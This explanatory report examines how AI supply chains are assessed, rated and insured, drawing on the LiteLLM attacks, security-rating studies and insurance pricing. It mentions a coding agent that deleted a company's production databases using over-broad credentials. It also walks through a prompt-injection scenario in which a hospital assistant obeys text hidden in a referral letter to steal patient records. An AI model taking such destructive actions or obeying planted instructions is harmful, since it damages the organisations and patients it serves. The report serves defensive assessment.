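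AIUC-1 comes closest to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created it for AI agents and also arranges insurance for them, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Besides reviewing policies and controls, the assessor tries to make the agent leak data or take actions it shouldn't. The standard calls for repeating these tests at least every three months. The hospital would probably learn more from those results than from another certificate for the vendor's management system.

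LiteLLM's experience supports testing the product directly. The company already advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials when it hired Veria Labs, an outside security firm, to examine the gateway after the March attack. LiteLLM then fixed several serious flaws that Veria Labs and independent researchers had reported. One let attackers bypass the login check if a customer had switched on an optional feature.

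### The dispute over Delve

Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that LiteLLM had obtained its compliance credentials through Delve, a startup that helps companies prepare for audits. In March 2026, an anonymous Substack post accused Delve of fabricating its customers' credentials.

Delve denied this on 20 March, four days before the attack on LiteLLM. According to TechInformed's summary, Delve said that it did not conduct audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors issued the final reports, and that customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. On 24 March it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system. It has also denied faking evidence.

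Delve's reply correctly describes who is supposed to issue a SOC 2 report, but it doesn't show that the evidence was real. An honest auditor who receives invented meeting minutes can sign an unsound report without knowing it. Auditors can reduce this risk by taking records directly from the audited company's systems, choosing their own samples and interviewing staff. They also need to be independent, which is harder to believe if they depend on the preparation company for work.

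The accusation concerned Delve's customers in general and doesn't prove that anyone fabricated evidence for LiteLLM. On 30 March LiteLLM said it would seek new credentials with the help of Vanta, another compliance company, and find independent auditors to check its controls. The announcement didn't mention Delve. TechInformed's account leaves the dispute unresolved. Someone with access to LiteLLM's old audit files could settle whether its evidence was fabricated by comparing the files with the company's records from the same months.

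It isn't clear from the outside which SOC 2 reports LiteLLM had. Apostol doesn't give a type. TechInformed traced two claims to LiteLLM's website. The company said on one page that it was certified for SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, and on another it offered Type I, Type II and ISO 27001 reports on request. Both could be true, since companies often get a Type I report before a Type II. But SOC 2 reports are usually confidential, so most outsiders can't check the dates, the auditor's name or any failures the auditor listed.

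### Would sound certificates have prevented the attack?

A completely sound audit of LiteLLM could have made the March attack less likely, but it could not have been relied on to prevent it. A good auditor might well have questioned why every step of the release pipeline had access to the publishing passwords, and SOC 2 has a criterion for managing vendors (CC9.2). But the criteria let the company choose its own controls, and neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 specifically requires a company to pin the version of its security scanner. LiteLLM's scanner, Trivy, was a well-known tool from a security company, so an ordinary vendor review would probably have approved it.

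The October attack is better evidence, because LiteLLM had improved its release process by then. After March it stopped releases for a week while outside experts investigated. According to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*, it also rebuilt the pipeline with separate environments and short-lived credentials. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes another safeguard, under which only an account tied to one office laptop could publish a release.

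*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains how the attackers got past all this. On 27 May 2026 someone accidentally put the master key to an experimental platform for AI coding agents in a public file. Staff quickly removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and took a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's account. The agents only needed a token that could propose code changes, but this one gave control of all LiteLLM's source code repositories.

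The attacker then stole tokens from two more engineers and redirected the release pipeline to malicious code. The attacker used one token to start the release and another to approve it. Approval would normally have required the special account in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to release fixes more often. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. Investigators have not linked this attack to the group behind the March attack, according to Ankura (2026).

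An auditor who visited in September could have correctly reported that every release needed approval from the office. But the auditor might have left the experimental agent platform out of the audit, even though its token could override the release controls.

In both cases, a company knew that attackers might have its credentials and didn't cancel them properly, although Aqua says only that this was the likely route. An assessor can test for this problem by asking a company for a list of the last ten keys it exposed and, with its permission, trying each one.

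### When an assessment goes out of date

LiteLLM's version number rose from 1.83 on 30 March to 1.107 on 21 October, about one step every nine days. The hospital's assistant has many other parts that change. If ten parts each change four times a year at random times, the chance that none has changed a month after the assessment is about 4%.

Most changes have little effect on security, but even a small one can matter a lot. In August 2026 a LiteLLM developer changed one line of code to hide credentials in the gateway's records of failed requests. LiteLLM's incident reports describe how, in unusual conditions, the change made those records roughly double in size with every retry, and one customer's service crashed repeatedly in September. This was an outage, not an intrusion, but small changes can also make a system easier to attack. Rewriting one sentence of the hospital assistant's prompt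 could make it more likely to follow instructions in a referral letter. Switching to a new model could do the same, even if the prompt stayed the same. If the assistant were given permission to send email, an attacker who controlled it could easily use it to send out the hospital's records.

The assessor can record which model, prompt, connectors, permissions and package versions the assessment covered. Software can then compare that record with the live system every hour and flag any changes for a new review. To detect changes a provider makes to a model without renaming it, the application firm can regularly repeat the answer comparison that assessors use on public services.

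Freezing every component would create other risks. After the March attack, LiteLLM confirmed that version 1.82.6 was free of the malware, but that version had a flaw in the way the gateway checked keys, which LiteLLM fixed in version 1.83.7. Waiting a few days before installing a new version gives others time to discover malware, but it leaves known flaws open for longer. LiteLLM now plans to distribute fixes for the worst flaws privately first, because attackers can use AI agents to turn a public fix into an attack. An assessor should find out whether the application firm would be among the first to get these private fixes.

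Continuous monitoring could have caught the October attack before the malicious release. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) reports that the attackers' secret-stealing jobs ran in LiteLLM's GitHub account 11 days before that release. The attackers also tried and failed to get approval for a change to the release system, then used the owner's token to switch off its protections. An automatic alert for that last step would have been simple to set up, though someone would still have had to act on it.

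The malicious version went out at about 4:40 in the morning in California. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 6:00, and PyPI blocked the package by 6:23. The container images stayed up until 7:20, partly because staff had to wake the people who could remove them. An assessor can test this kind of response by reporting a simulated malicious release before dawn and timing what follows. Speed also matters to customers. According to Help Net Security, Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after taking them.

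Monitoring software is part of the supply chain, and Trivy shows how badly a security tool with too much access can fail. A monitor should run in its own environment, with permission to read what it checks but not to publish releases or see passwords. Its logs should go somewhere the company's administrators can't erase them. According to LiteLLM's early report on the October attack, the attackers used a third engineer's account to delete the records of the malicious release.

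## Combining the findings into one risk score

Suppose the encryption module in the hospital's assistant has a FIPS certificate, the cloud provider has ISO/IEC 27001 certification, an auditor has tested the model, and the application firm has a clean SOC 2 report. Every major part of the assistant now has a credential, but the assistant can still be easy to attack even if all the findings are correct.

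### Why certified parts don't make a certified whole

Each assessor examines only an agreed scope, and there may be gaps between the scopes. For example, all four reports could omit the gateway that carries every request from the application to the model. A SOC 2 report can also name an important supplier, such as the cloud provider, without covering that supplier's controls.

Assumptions can also conflict. A laboratory may certify a server's protections on the assumption that only trusted staff can touch it, while the data centre may let contractors near it because managers believe those protections would prevent tampering. SOC 2 reports also list things the customer has to do, such as closing the accounts of former employees, and these may not get done if nobody at the hospital has read that page.

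Other weaknesses exist only when components are combined. A model that obeys instructions hidden in a referral letter is mostly a nuisance if it can only write summaries, and a connector that searches patient records is ordinary hospital software. If the model can use the connector, someone who writes a referral letter can steal other patients' records.

A dependency graph helps an assessor find the gaps. It has a point for each component and an arrow to everything that component relies on. The assessor can follow the arrows from the assistant and mark which report covers each point, and any point left unmarked is a gap.

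The graph also shows which components are shared. Suppose a hospital uses three applications, each with a 3% chance a year of failing through its own fault, and all three rely on the same gateway, which has a 2% chance of compromise. Each application then has about a 5% chance of failing. The chance of losing all three is about 1 in 50, because a compromised gateway would take them all down. An assessor who treated the three failures as unrelated would put it at about 1 in 8,000.

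*Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (Hu, Levi and colleagues, 2022) maps the digital suppliers of 38,345 companies in health care, retail, and oil and gas. The graph has over 600,000 links from these companies to their direct suppliers and over eight million from those suppliers to their own suppliers. In retail, a few suppliers served almost every company. But the team worked from public traces such as internet address records and links on websites. A build tool like Trivy would probably not have appeared in these traces, so an assessor also needs the firm's bill of materials and list of build tools.

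### Assurance cases

A graph shows what the assistant depends on, but not whether the whole system is secure. To argue that a system is safe, engineers in the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries use an assurance case, which breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the hospital, the main claim might be that an outsider can't use the assistant to copy other patients' records.

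| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can open only the current patient's record | The assessor logged in with its credentials and tried to open others | The hospital's record system enforces the limit |
| The running gateway is the version the assessor reviewed | A signed build record that names the right source | No attacker controls the release pipeline |
| Cloud staff can't read the assistant's memory | The chip's attestation | Nobody can attach a device to the server |
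| Nothing has changed since the assessment | An hourly comparison with the assessed system | The monitoring software is sound |

Each assumption needs its own evidence, or someone has to accept it openly as a risk. This would expose the conflict between the laboratory and the data centre. The attestation is good evidence only if nobody can attach a device to the server, and a data centre that admits contractors has to show how it prevents that.

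An assurance case can also help with scoring. If the assessor thinks each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%, however the claims are related. This is useful because usually nobody knows how they are related. But the 20% limit doesn't account for claims missing from the case. For example, the table leaves out the assistant's logs, where an outsider might find the same patient records.

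A tidy argument also doesn't guarantee careful thought. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. An assessor should spend at least as much time trying to disprove each claim as collecting evidence for it.

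### What a pass tells a buyer

Even a good assessor makes mistakes, so a pass should change a buyer's view of a supplier only as far as the assessor's record justifies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suppliers are seriously weak. A strict assessor catches 80% of the weak suppliers and wrongly fails 10% of the sound ones, while a lenient assessor catches 10% and wrongly fails 1%.

| | Strict assessor | Lenient assessor |
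|---|---|---|
| Weak suppliers that pass | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Sound suppliers that pass | 855 of 950 | about 940 of 950 |
| Chance that a supplier that passed is weak | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Chance that a supplier that failed is weak | 30% | 34% |

A pass from the lenient assessor is worth little because it barely lowers the 5% chance of weakness that the buyer started with. If a weak supplier costs the buyer $100,000 a year more in expected losses than a sound one, a strict pass is worth about $3,800 a year and a lenient pass about $430. A fail from either assessor is informative, but most suppliers that fail are sound, so the buyer should ask for a second examination before dropping one.

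In general, when a supplier passes, the buyer multiplies the prior odds that it is weak by the ratio of the share of weak suppliers that pass to the share of sound suppliers that pass. That ratio is 0.22 for the strict assessor and 0.91 for the lenient one. The result also depends on how common weak suppliers are. If 30% of suppliers were weak, one that passed the strict assessment would still have an almost 9% chance of being weak.

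Buyers rarely know these rates. An assessor who passes 98% of clients may be lenient or may have good clients, and only later breaches or a second examination can show which. *STRisk* (2024) cites a rough measurement by Ikegami and Kikuchi, who found that the time between breaches was 10% longer where an organization had an external audit. At a steady rate, that means about 9% fewer breaches a year, though some of the difference may be because careful organizations are more likely to hire auditors.

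### A credit score for supply chains

In 2020, Norris and colleagues proposed giving American defence suppliers a score instead of a pass or fail. The proposal didn't cover AI companies. They modelled the score on FICO, which is used in over 90% of American lending decisions. FICO combines five factors: payment history, amounts owed, length of credit history, types of credit and new credit. A borrower's score can differ slightly between credit bureaus.

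Under one proposal, several raters would compete to score each firm's supply chain. Some would be private companies, others public bodies or non-profits, perhaps backed by an industry association. Each would choose its own factors, such as the number and location of a firm's suppliers, and fit its formula to past failures. As new failures emerged, the raters would improve their formulas, and customers would move to the most accurate raters. Raters would publish the main factors and their weights so that firms knew what to improve, but would keep the details secret. Listed companies could disclose their scores in annual reports, and a government buyer could set a minimum score for bidders.

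Norris and colleagues admit that firms with poor scores might stop bidding for defence work, where some parts have only one or two possible suppliers. They suggest that Congress help pay for security, since the costs weigh most on small firms. They also acknowledge that firms might pursue higher scores instead of better security, or hide problems far down the supply chain, and that some foreign governments won't allow inspections. They mainly deal with missing information by counting it as risk, so a supplier who can't or won't provide evidence gets a worse score. That is sensible for a defence contractor but would be harsh on the unpaid maintainer of a software package, who may have good security and no time to document it.

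An AI version of the defence score would need two changes. It would have to leave out dependence on foreign materials such as rare earths, which is mostly a risk of supply interruption rather than insecurity. It would also have to measure harm to others, because a price must be based on expected loss. A package maintainer with a 1% annual chance of a breach that would cost other firms $500 million creates an expected loss of $5 million a year. An application firm with a 5% annual chance of causing others a $10 million loss creates one-tenth as much, but a score based only on the chance of a breach would rank it as the worse risk.

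### Too few failures to learn from

People who sell cybersecurity ratings also like to compare them to credit scores. Aleksandr Yampolskiy, the chief executive of SecurityScorecard, has argued that companies need a universal measure of cyber risk just as finance needed credit scores. But credit scores are based on millions of repayment records. A missed payment is easy to recognize, and the lender has good reason to record it. There are few serious security failures at AI suppliers, and the victims may not notice them or may not report them.

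Suppose there are 500 AI suppliers, and a score divides them into a better half with a 1% chance of a serious breach each year and a worse half with a 3% chance. Together, the suppliers would have only about ten serious breaches a year. A researcher would need roughly three years of data for an 80% chance of confirming the difference between the halves by the usual statistical standard. If suppliers disclosed only half of their breaches, it would take about six years. A credit bureau with millions of borrowers could make the same check in a month.

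By then, the suppliers would have replaced most of the models and software that the raters had scored, and attackers would have changed their methods. This weakens the case that competition will reward the most accurate rater, since customers might wait years to find out which one that is. Raters could learn faster from near misses, such as stolen keys that nobody used, if suppliers had to report them.

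### Do cybersecurity ratings predict breaches?

Bitsight, SecurityScorecard and similar companies already score an organization's security from the outside, using signs such as out-of-date software, badly configured encryption and spam from infected machines. Bitsight's scale runs from 250 to 900, and higher is better.

Much of the research uses Bitsight's data. The company describes its own study in *From the Server Room to the Board Room*. Choi and Johnson (2021) studied hospitals in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, and Hu and colleagues tested ratings alongside their supplier graph. In *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared ratings with its clients' reported incidents and claims.

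| Study | Sample | Result | Link to Bitsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitsight | 27,458 companies and a database of 2,671 breaches | Companies rated 400 or below were over five times as likely to have a public breach as those rated 700 or above | Its own study |
| Choi and Johnson | 588 hospitals, 2014 to 2019 | Each extra point went with 0.6% lower odds of a breach | Supplied ratings but no money; one author held options in the company |
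| Hu and colleagues | 38,345 companies, of which 3.29% had a breach in three years | Ratings raised predictive accuracy from 76.5% to 77.8% | Supplied data and feedback; an MIT laboratory partly funded one author |
| Marsh McLennan | About 12,000 organizations, 2018 to 2021 | Those rated 300 to 500 were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as those rated 750 or more | Supplied ratings but had no access to the broker's data |

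The ratings contain information about risk. In the hospital study, each extra point goes with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, which compounds to about 45% lower odds for a hospital that gains 100 points. Choi and Johnson controlled for fixed differences between hospitals, so the result doesn't simply reflect which ones are large, but the estimate is still imprecise. Their abstract and main text also give different breach probabilities for low-rated hospitals (14% to 33% and 38% to 49%), so the change in odds is the safer figure to use.

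Hu and colleagues give more reason for caution. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen company that had a breach as riskier than one that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. A model that used only each company's industry and number of employees scored 76.5%. Adding the rating raised the score by 1.3 points, and adding information about suppliers raised it by one more, so an insurer could get most of this accuracy without buying a rating. Both gains were still statistically significant, and even a small gain can be valuable when breaches are expensive.

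The supplier data mattered most for small companies that looked safe because of their size. The ten companies whose ranking rose most had 100 employees or fewer, and most had far more supplier connections than average. This supports scoring the supply chain as well as the company, although a long list of suppliers may simply be a sign of complicated computer systems.

Even with a ratio of 4.8, the worst-rated organizations may be unlikely to have an incident in a given year. If the best-rated had a 1% chance, the worst-rated would have a 4.8% chance, and about 95 in 100 of them would get through the year without one. Marsh McLennan doesn't report adjusting these figures for size or industry. Bitsight's *Marsh McLennan Study* describes a comparison of 365,000 organizations, but that is the number Bitsight supplied ratings for. Marsh McLennan could match only about 12,000 of them to its clients.

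The broker's most useful finding may be that four components of the rating, including how quickly an organization patches its systems, each correlated with incidents more strongly than the overall score did. Bitsight had given those components too little weight and said it planned to correct this. Norris and colleagues had hoped for this kind of refinement, which required an outsider with loss records.

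Other evidence is weaker. SecurityScorecard's own report claims that companies with its lowest grade are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those with its highest (cited in Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*). In *Risky Business*, Edwards (2019) found from Bitsight data on nearly 37,000 organizations that bad configurations were associated with more botnet infections, in which criminals control a machine remotely. An infection is a sign of poor security but may never lead to a loss.

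None of these studies tests a score for AI systems. An outside scan can't detect poisoned training data or an assistant with too many permissions. It might have found LiteLLM's exposed master key, but only before staff removed the file. Outside ratings of AI suppliers are probably most useful as a cheap way to decide which ones need a proper examination.

### How suppliers could game a score

Once a score affects sales, suppliers will look for the cheapest way to raise it. Whether that does any harm depends on which factor they improve. A borrower who pays bills on time to improve a credit score becomes a better risk, and a company that patches its systems faster to improve its rating becomes safer. The harm comes from factors that indicate good security but do little to produce it.

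Suppose 80% of sound suppliers and 30% of weak ones use a particular email setting. If 5% of all suppliers are weak, only about 2% of those with the setting are weak. A rater notices this and rewards the setting, so weak suppliers begin to adopt it. Once 80% of weak suppliers have it, a supplier with the setting is as likely to be weak as any other, but the rater still gives it a better score.

Hanad and colleagues studied a commercial platform that runs 40 checks on an organization's email and gives a score out of 100. Adding one setting, DMARC, raised the predicted email score by about 10 points on average, with a typical error of about 8. DMARC helps other mail servers reject messages falsely sent in a company's name. It is worth having because it makes some phishing harder, but it does nothing to stop a malicious gateway package.

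Raters keep their formulas secret partly to prevent this, but secrecy may not last. Hanad and colleagues trained a model on the platform's past results, and it predicted the scores of organizations it hadn't seen to within 0.8 points on average. They built it so that the platform could advise customers without revealing exact scores, but a supplier could use such a model to find the easiest ways to raise its score. The model was trained on the platform's records, though a consultant with enough clients might be able to build a less accurate version.

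Secrecy also makes it hard for a supplier to challenge an unfair score. A rater could keep its formula private but still publish how many organizations in each score band later had a breach, and have an outside body check the count. The rater should also state how much evidence each score uses. When Hanad and colleagues cut the number of checks from 22 to 18, the share of their model's predictions that moved by more than two points rose from 2% to 69%. That result concerns their model, not the platform's formula, but it is a good reason to distrust a precise score that depends on a few checks.

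### One rater or several?

Several raters can catch each other's mistakes. If two strict assessors work independently and both pass a supplier, the chance that it is weak falls from 1.2% to about 0.3%. The gain is smaller if both rely on the same evidence, because they tend to miss the same faults. Hanad and colleagues cite a comparison in which rating companies disagreed substantially when scoring the same organizations. Such disagreement is a useful warning to a buyer who sees all the scores.

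The effect reverses if the supplier chooses which result to show. A weak supplier has a 20% chance of passing one strict assessment, but a 49% chance of passing at least one of three. If every supplier can try three times and show only a pass, the chance that a supplier showing a pass is weak rises to 2.5%, about double the chance with a single attempt. Raters who need suppliers' business may also lower their standards, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008.

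Suppliers can less easily shop around for a good outside rating, because a rater doesn't need their permission to scan their public systems. Only deeper assessments could find faults in an AI system, and those do need permission. A public register could list each assessment before it begins and record the result, so that buyers could see any failed assessments that came before a pass. Suppliers could still get around the register if assessors were willing to give them an informal opinion first.

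## Why insurers struggle to price the risk

Even an unbiased score won't change what a supplier spends on security until it has financial consequences for the supplier. Insurers are the obvious candidates to impose them, because they already charge riskier firms more.

### How an insurer builds a premium

A premium, the yearly price of a policy, has to cover the insurer's expected payouts, its expenses and the cost of its capital. The hypothetical supplier of hospital software has a 5% chance each year of a breach that costs it $10 million, so an insurer covering the whole loss would pay out an average of $500,000 a year. Commissions, staff and claims handling might take 30% of the premium.

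The insurer also needs money in reserve for years when claims are far above average. Investors who supply that money could earn a return elsewhere, so they might expect 10% a year. If the insurer holds $2 million against this policy, the capital costs $200,000 a year. The premium P then has to equal $500,000 + $200,000 + 0.3P, so P is $1 million.

If an assessor confirms that the supplier has the control that cuts the chance of a breach to 2%, the expected payout falls to $200,000 and the premium to about $571,000. The discount is accurate, but the supplier still wouldn't buy the control to get it, because the control costs $2 million a year and would save only $429,000 in premiums.

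The insurer could instead make the control a condition of cover. If hospitals buy only from insured vendors, the supplier has to pay for the control or lose its customers. Conditions also make sense when a weakness has a known remedy. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think controls should come before coverage when an AI system can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out, a combination called the "lethal trifecta". The hospital's assistant would have all three if it could open patient records, read referral letters and send email. An insurer could refuse to cover the assistant until someone removed its permission to send email.

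Without an assessor, the insurer faces the lemons problem in reverse, because the buyer knows more about the risk than the seller. If half of such suppliers have the control, the insurer has to charge each of them about $786,000. Those with the control overpay by more than $200,000 and may go without insurance, which leaves the insurer with riskier customers and forces the price up. A supplier may also become careless once it is insured, which insurers call moral hazard.

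An assessment has to cost little compared with the premium. The most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is 30% to 60% of even a $1 million premium. For a firm that pays $24,000 a year in premiums, the insurer can afford only a questionnaire and perhaps an outside scan.

### One hundred policies and one shared component

An insurer calculates how much capital it needs for all its policies together. The amount depends heavily on whether its customers have losses at the same time.

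If 100 firms each have a 2% chance a year of losing $1 million, their losses average $2 million a year in total. If the losses are independent, six or fewer firms will suffer a loss in at least 99% of years, so an insurer that wants to survive 99% of years must be able to pay $6 million. Premiums for expected losses supply $2 million of that. Investors supply the other $4 million, which costs $400,000 a year, or $4,000 per firm. Ignoring expenses, each firm pays a premium of $24,000 a year.

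Now suppose all 100 firms rely on one gateway that has a 2% chance of failing. In most years no firm makes a claim, but if the gateway fails, all 100 do, and the insurer owes $100 million. To cover that, it needs $98 million from investors, which costs $9.8 million a year.

| How the firms' losses are related | 99th-percentile year | Capital from investors | Premium per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $6 million | $4 million | $24,000 |
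| Five gateways, 20 firms on each | $20 million | $18 million | $38,000 |
| One gateway for everyone | $100 million | $98 million | $118,000 |

Each firm's expected loss is $20,000 in every row. A firm quoted $118,000 for $1 million of cover would probably do without it.

The middle row shows what an insurer can gain by choosing customers that rely on different gateways. To do this, the insurer has to know which gateway each customer uses, and two applications from different vendors may use the same one. The assessor's dependency graph could therefore be worth more to the insurer than the assessor's verdict on any single firm.

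The capital requirement also depends on the percentile chosen. If the shared gateway had a 0.9% chance of failing instead of 2%, the 99th-percentile loss would be zero, and the formula would require no capital. European rules use the 99.5th percentile, which would include this loss but not the loss from a gateway with a 0.4% chance of failing. An insurer also has to estimate how much it would lose in years worse than its cut-off.

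An executive at Aon, a large insurance broker, has said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The correlated claims are more dangerous, even if they also total $400 million, because an insurer may not know how many of its customers depend on the provider until it fails. Some insurers therefore exclude any event in which one AI failure affects many customers at once, which leaves customers without cover when the most widely used components fail.

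### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. This was an outage rather than a security failure, since nobody had attacked anything, but it is still the best recent example of how much damage the failure of a single shared component can do.

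Parametrix, a company that models and insures outages, estimated that the Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, which builds risk models for insurers, put insured losses worldwide at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. These were early estimates, not counts of paid claims. The $5.4 billion also leaves out smaller companies and most of the world, so the total loss was larger.

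Insurers got through the CrowdStrike outage comfortably, partly because their customers bore most of the cost. Many cyber policies cover lost business only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours, and large companies usually accept high deductibles, the part of a loss they pay themselves. Airlines, banks and hospitals also paid the premiums for this cover, so raising premiums after the outage would have made CrowdStrike's customers pay more without charging CrowdStrike anything.

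### Why the expected loss is hard to estimate

The examples so far take the chance and cost of a breach as given, but insurers of AI suppliers have few past losses from which to estimate either. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) cites losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada, whose chatbot misinformed a customer, to $1.5 billion for Anthropic, which settled a copyright case. This range is of limited use because it mixes errors, fraud and copyright.

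The public databases have the same problem. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports the counts from RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 concerned misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of 249 lawsuits concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. An insurer who used either count to price a supplier's insecurity would mostly be pricing other risks. Martin Eling, an insurance economist, found that reported cases grew by 30% to 62% a year across four databases. He warns that some of this growth comes from wider use of AI and better reporting, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

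Rare, enormous losses make a short record even less reliable. If 99 breaches in 100 cost $1 million and the other one costs $500 million, the average breach costs about $6 million. An insurer that had seen only 50 breaches would have a 60% chance of having seen no large ones, in which case it would estimate the average at $1 million.

Insurers that lack a long record of losses can price hypothetical events instead. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the American government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. For a compromised gateway, an insurer would have to count the policyholders who use it, estimate how many would install the bad version, and add up what each policy would pay. The exercise would reveal shared components that the insurer hadn't noticed, but it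 wouldn't show how likely the event is, which also affects the premium.

Attackers also adapt to the security measures insurers reward. Fires don't adapt to sprinklers, but criminals who can't get past a control will look for a way around it. LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline after the March attack, and in October attackers got in through an experimental platform for coding agents. If an insurer had given LiteLLM a discount in September for its improvements, it would have based the price on the route used in March.

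A typical policy lasts a year, but the AI product it covers may change every week. Some AI policies therefore cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This protects the insurer from changes it hasn't assessed. But if the model developer replaces the model during the policy, the application firm may have no cover until it tells the insurer, which gives the firm a reason to delay security updates.

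### Which policy pays?

Disputes about the cause of a loss add to the uncertainty. If the hospital assistant's summary leaves out an allergy and the patient dies, the omission might come from hidden text in a referral letter, poisoned training data, a compromised gateway or an ordinary mistake by the model. The doctor also failed to catch it. Each explanation may mean that a different firm is liable and a different policy applies.

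National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* works through a similar case. If a doctor reads an AI-generated note and misses a mistake in it, the doctor's malpractice insurance should pay. If the note automatically fills in a prescription without anyone reading it, it is less clear which insurance should pay. AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, has published a report with four examples of AI losses that would each involve different policies. But *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that the report doesn't specify which policy would pay for which loss.

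Cyber policies have a gap for losses that involve no intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases in nine seconds, using a credential with too many permissions. Infosecurity Magazine notes that many cyber policies assume someone unauthorized got in, but this agent used valid credentials. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* describes insurers rewriting their definitions to deal with such cases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also raised the question of when cover applies.

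To price a policy, an insurer has to guess how a court will read the contract as well as how likely a loss is. If the expected loss is $20,000 and there is an even chance that the policy applies, the expected payout is $10,000, plus the legal costs of the dispute. If a court later interprets the same wording in favour of customers, the expected payout doubles on every similar policy at once.

### Losses that no policyholder suffers

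The biggest problem in pricing supply-chain risk, which would remain even if all of these were solved, is that a premium can accurately reflect the supplier's own losses and still leave out the hospitals' expected losses of $25 million a year, because the insurer doesn't have to pay them. The premium includes this security externality only if the supplier is liable for the harm, which depends on the law and the supplier's contracts.

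Full liability would make the control worth buying if insurance covered every loss, but insurers are unlikely to offer a $510 million policy, which is what it would take to cover the full cost of one breach. With a $25 million limit, the control would cut the insurer's expected payout by only $750,000 a year. A small supplier with few other assets might ignore losses above the limit, because they would bankrupt it anyway.

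The hospitals' insurers could supply some of the missing incentive. If a hospital's policy covers vendor breaches and its insurer can tell which suppliers have the control, the insurer could take $15,000 a year off the premium when the hospital chooses one of them. The discount would far exceed the hospital's share of the control's cost, so the supplier would have a reason to buy the control even without being liable. The insurer would need a trustworthy score for every important vendor, and the discount would still not reflect patients' losses that the hospital doesn't have to pay.

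### How cyber insurers set their prices

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and its early prices were crude. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined the policies and price schedules that American insurers had filed with state regulators. Many insurers charged a simple flat rate based on expected loss. Others adjusted the rate for the firm's revenue or assets, its industry, the policy limit and the deductible. Only the more sophisticated schedules used information about the firm's security, collected by questionnaire. Schneier's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of the study.

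A cyber insurer's rate schedule often multiplies a base price by a series of factors. A firm's revenue might give a base price of $20,000, which the insurer multiplies by 1.2 for a risky industry, 0.9 for a high deductible and 0.85 for good answers to security questions. The premium is then $18,360. The good answers save the firm about $3,200, which wouldn't pay for much of a security programme.

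Insurers have since asked for more evidence. Allen describes how questionnaires, and later outside assessments, became a standard checklist for corporate security during the 2010s. Marsh McLennan's comparison of security ratings with its clients' claims showed that a broker can test which controls go with fewer losses. But progress has been uneven. *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, by Jain, Hrle and Woods, examined 50 home and personal cyber policies in the United States and Britain. It found no sign of discounts for antivirus software or multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The median personal cyber policy cost $99 a year, and at that price checking a customer's security would cost more than the insurer could save.

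Insurers are now adding questions about AI. Allen reports that underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, ask about AI governance as a condition of cover. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests asking whether a named person is responsible for each autonomous system and what stops an agent from reaching data it doesn't need. The questions are sensible, but the insurer still has to trust the customer's answers.

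### AI exclusions and AI policies in late 2026

Insurers responded to AI in 2026 by excluding it, covering it explicitly or leaving their policies unchanged. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that don't mention AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Customers with these policies may have to go to court to find out whether they are covered.

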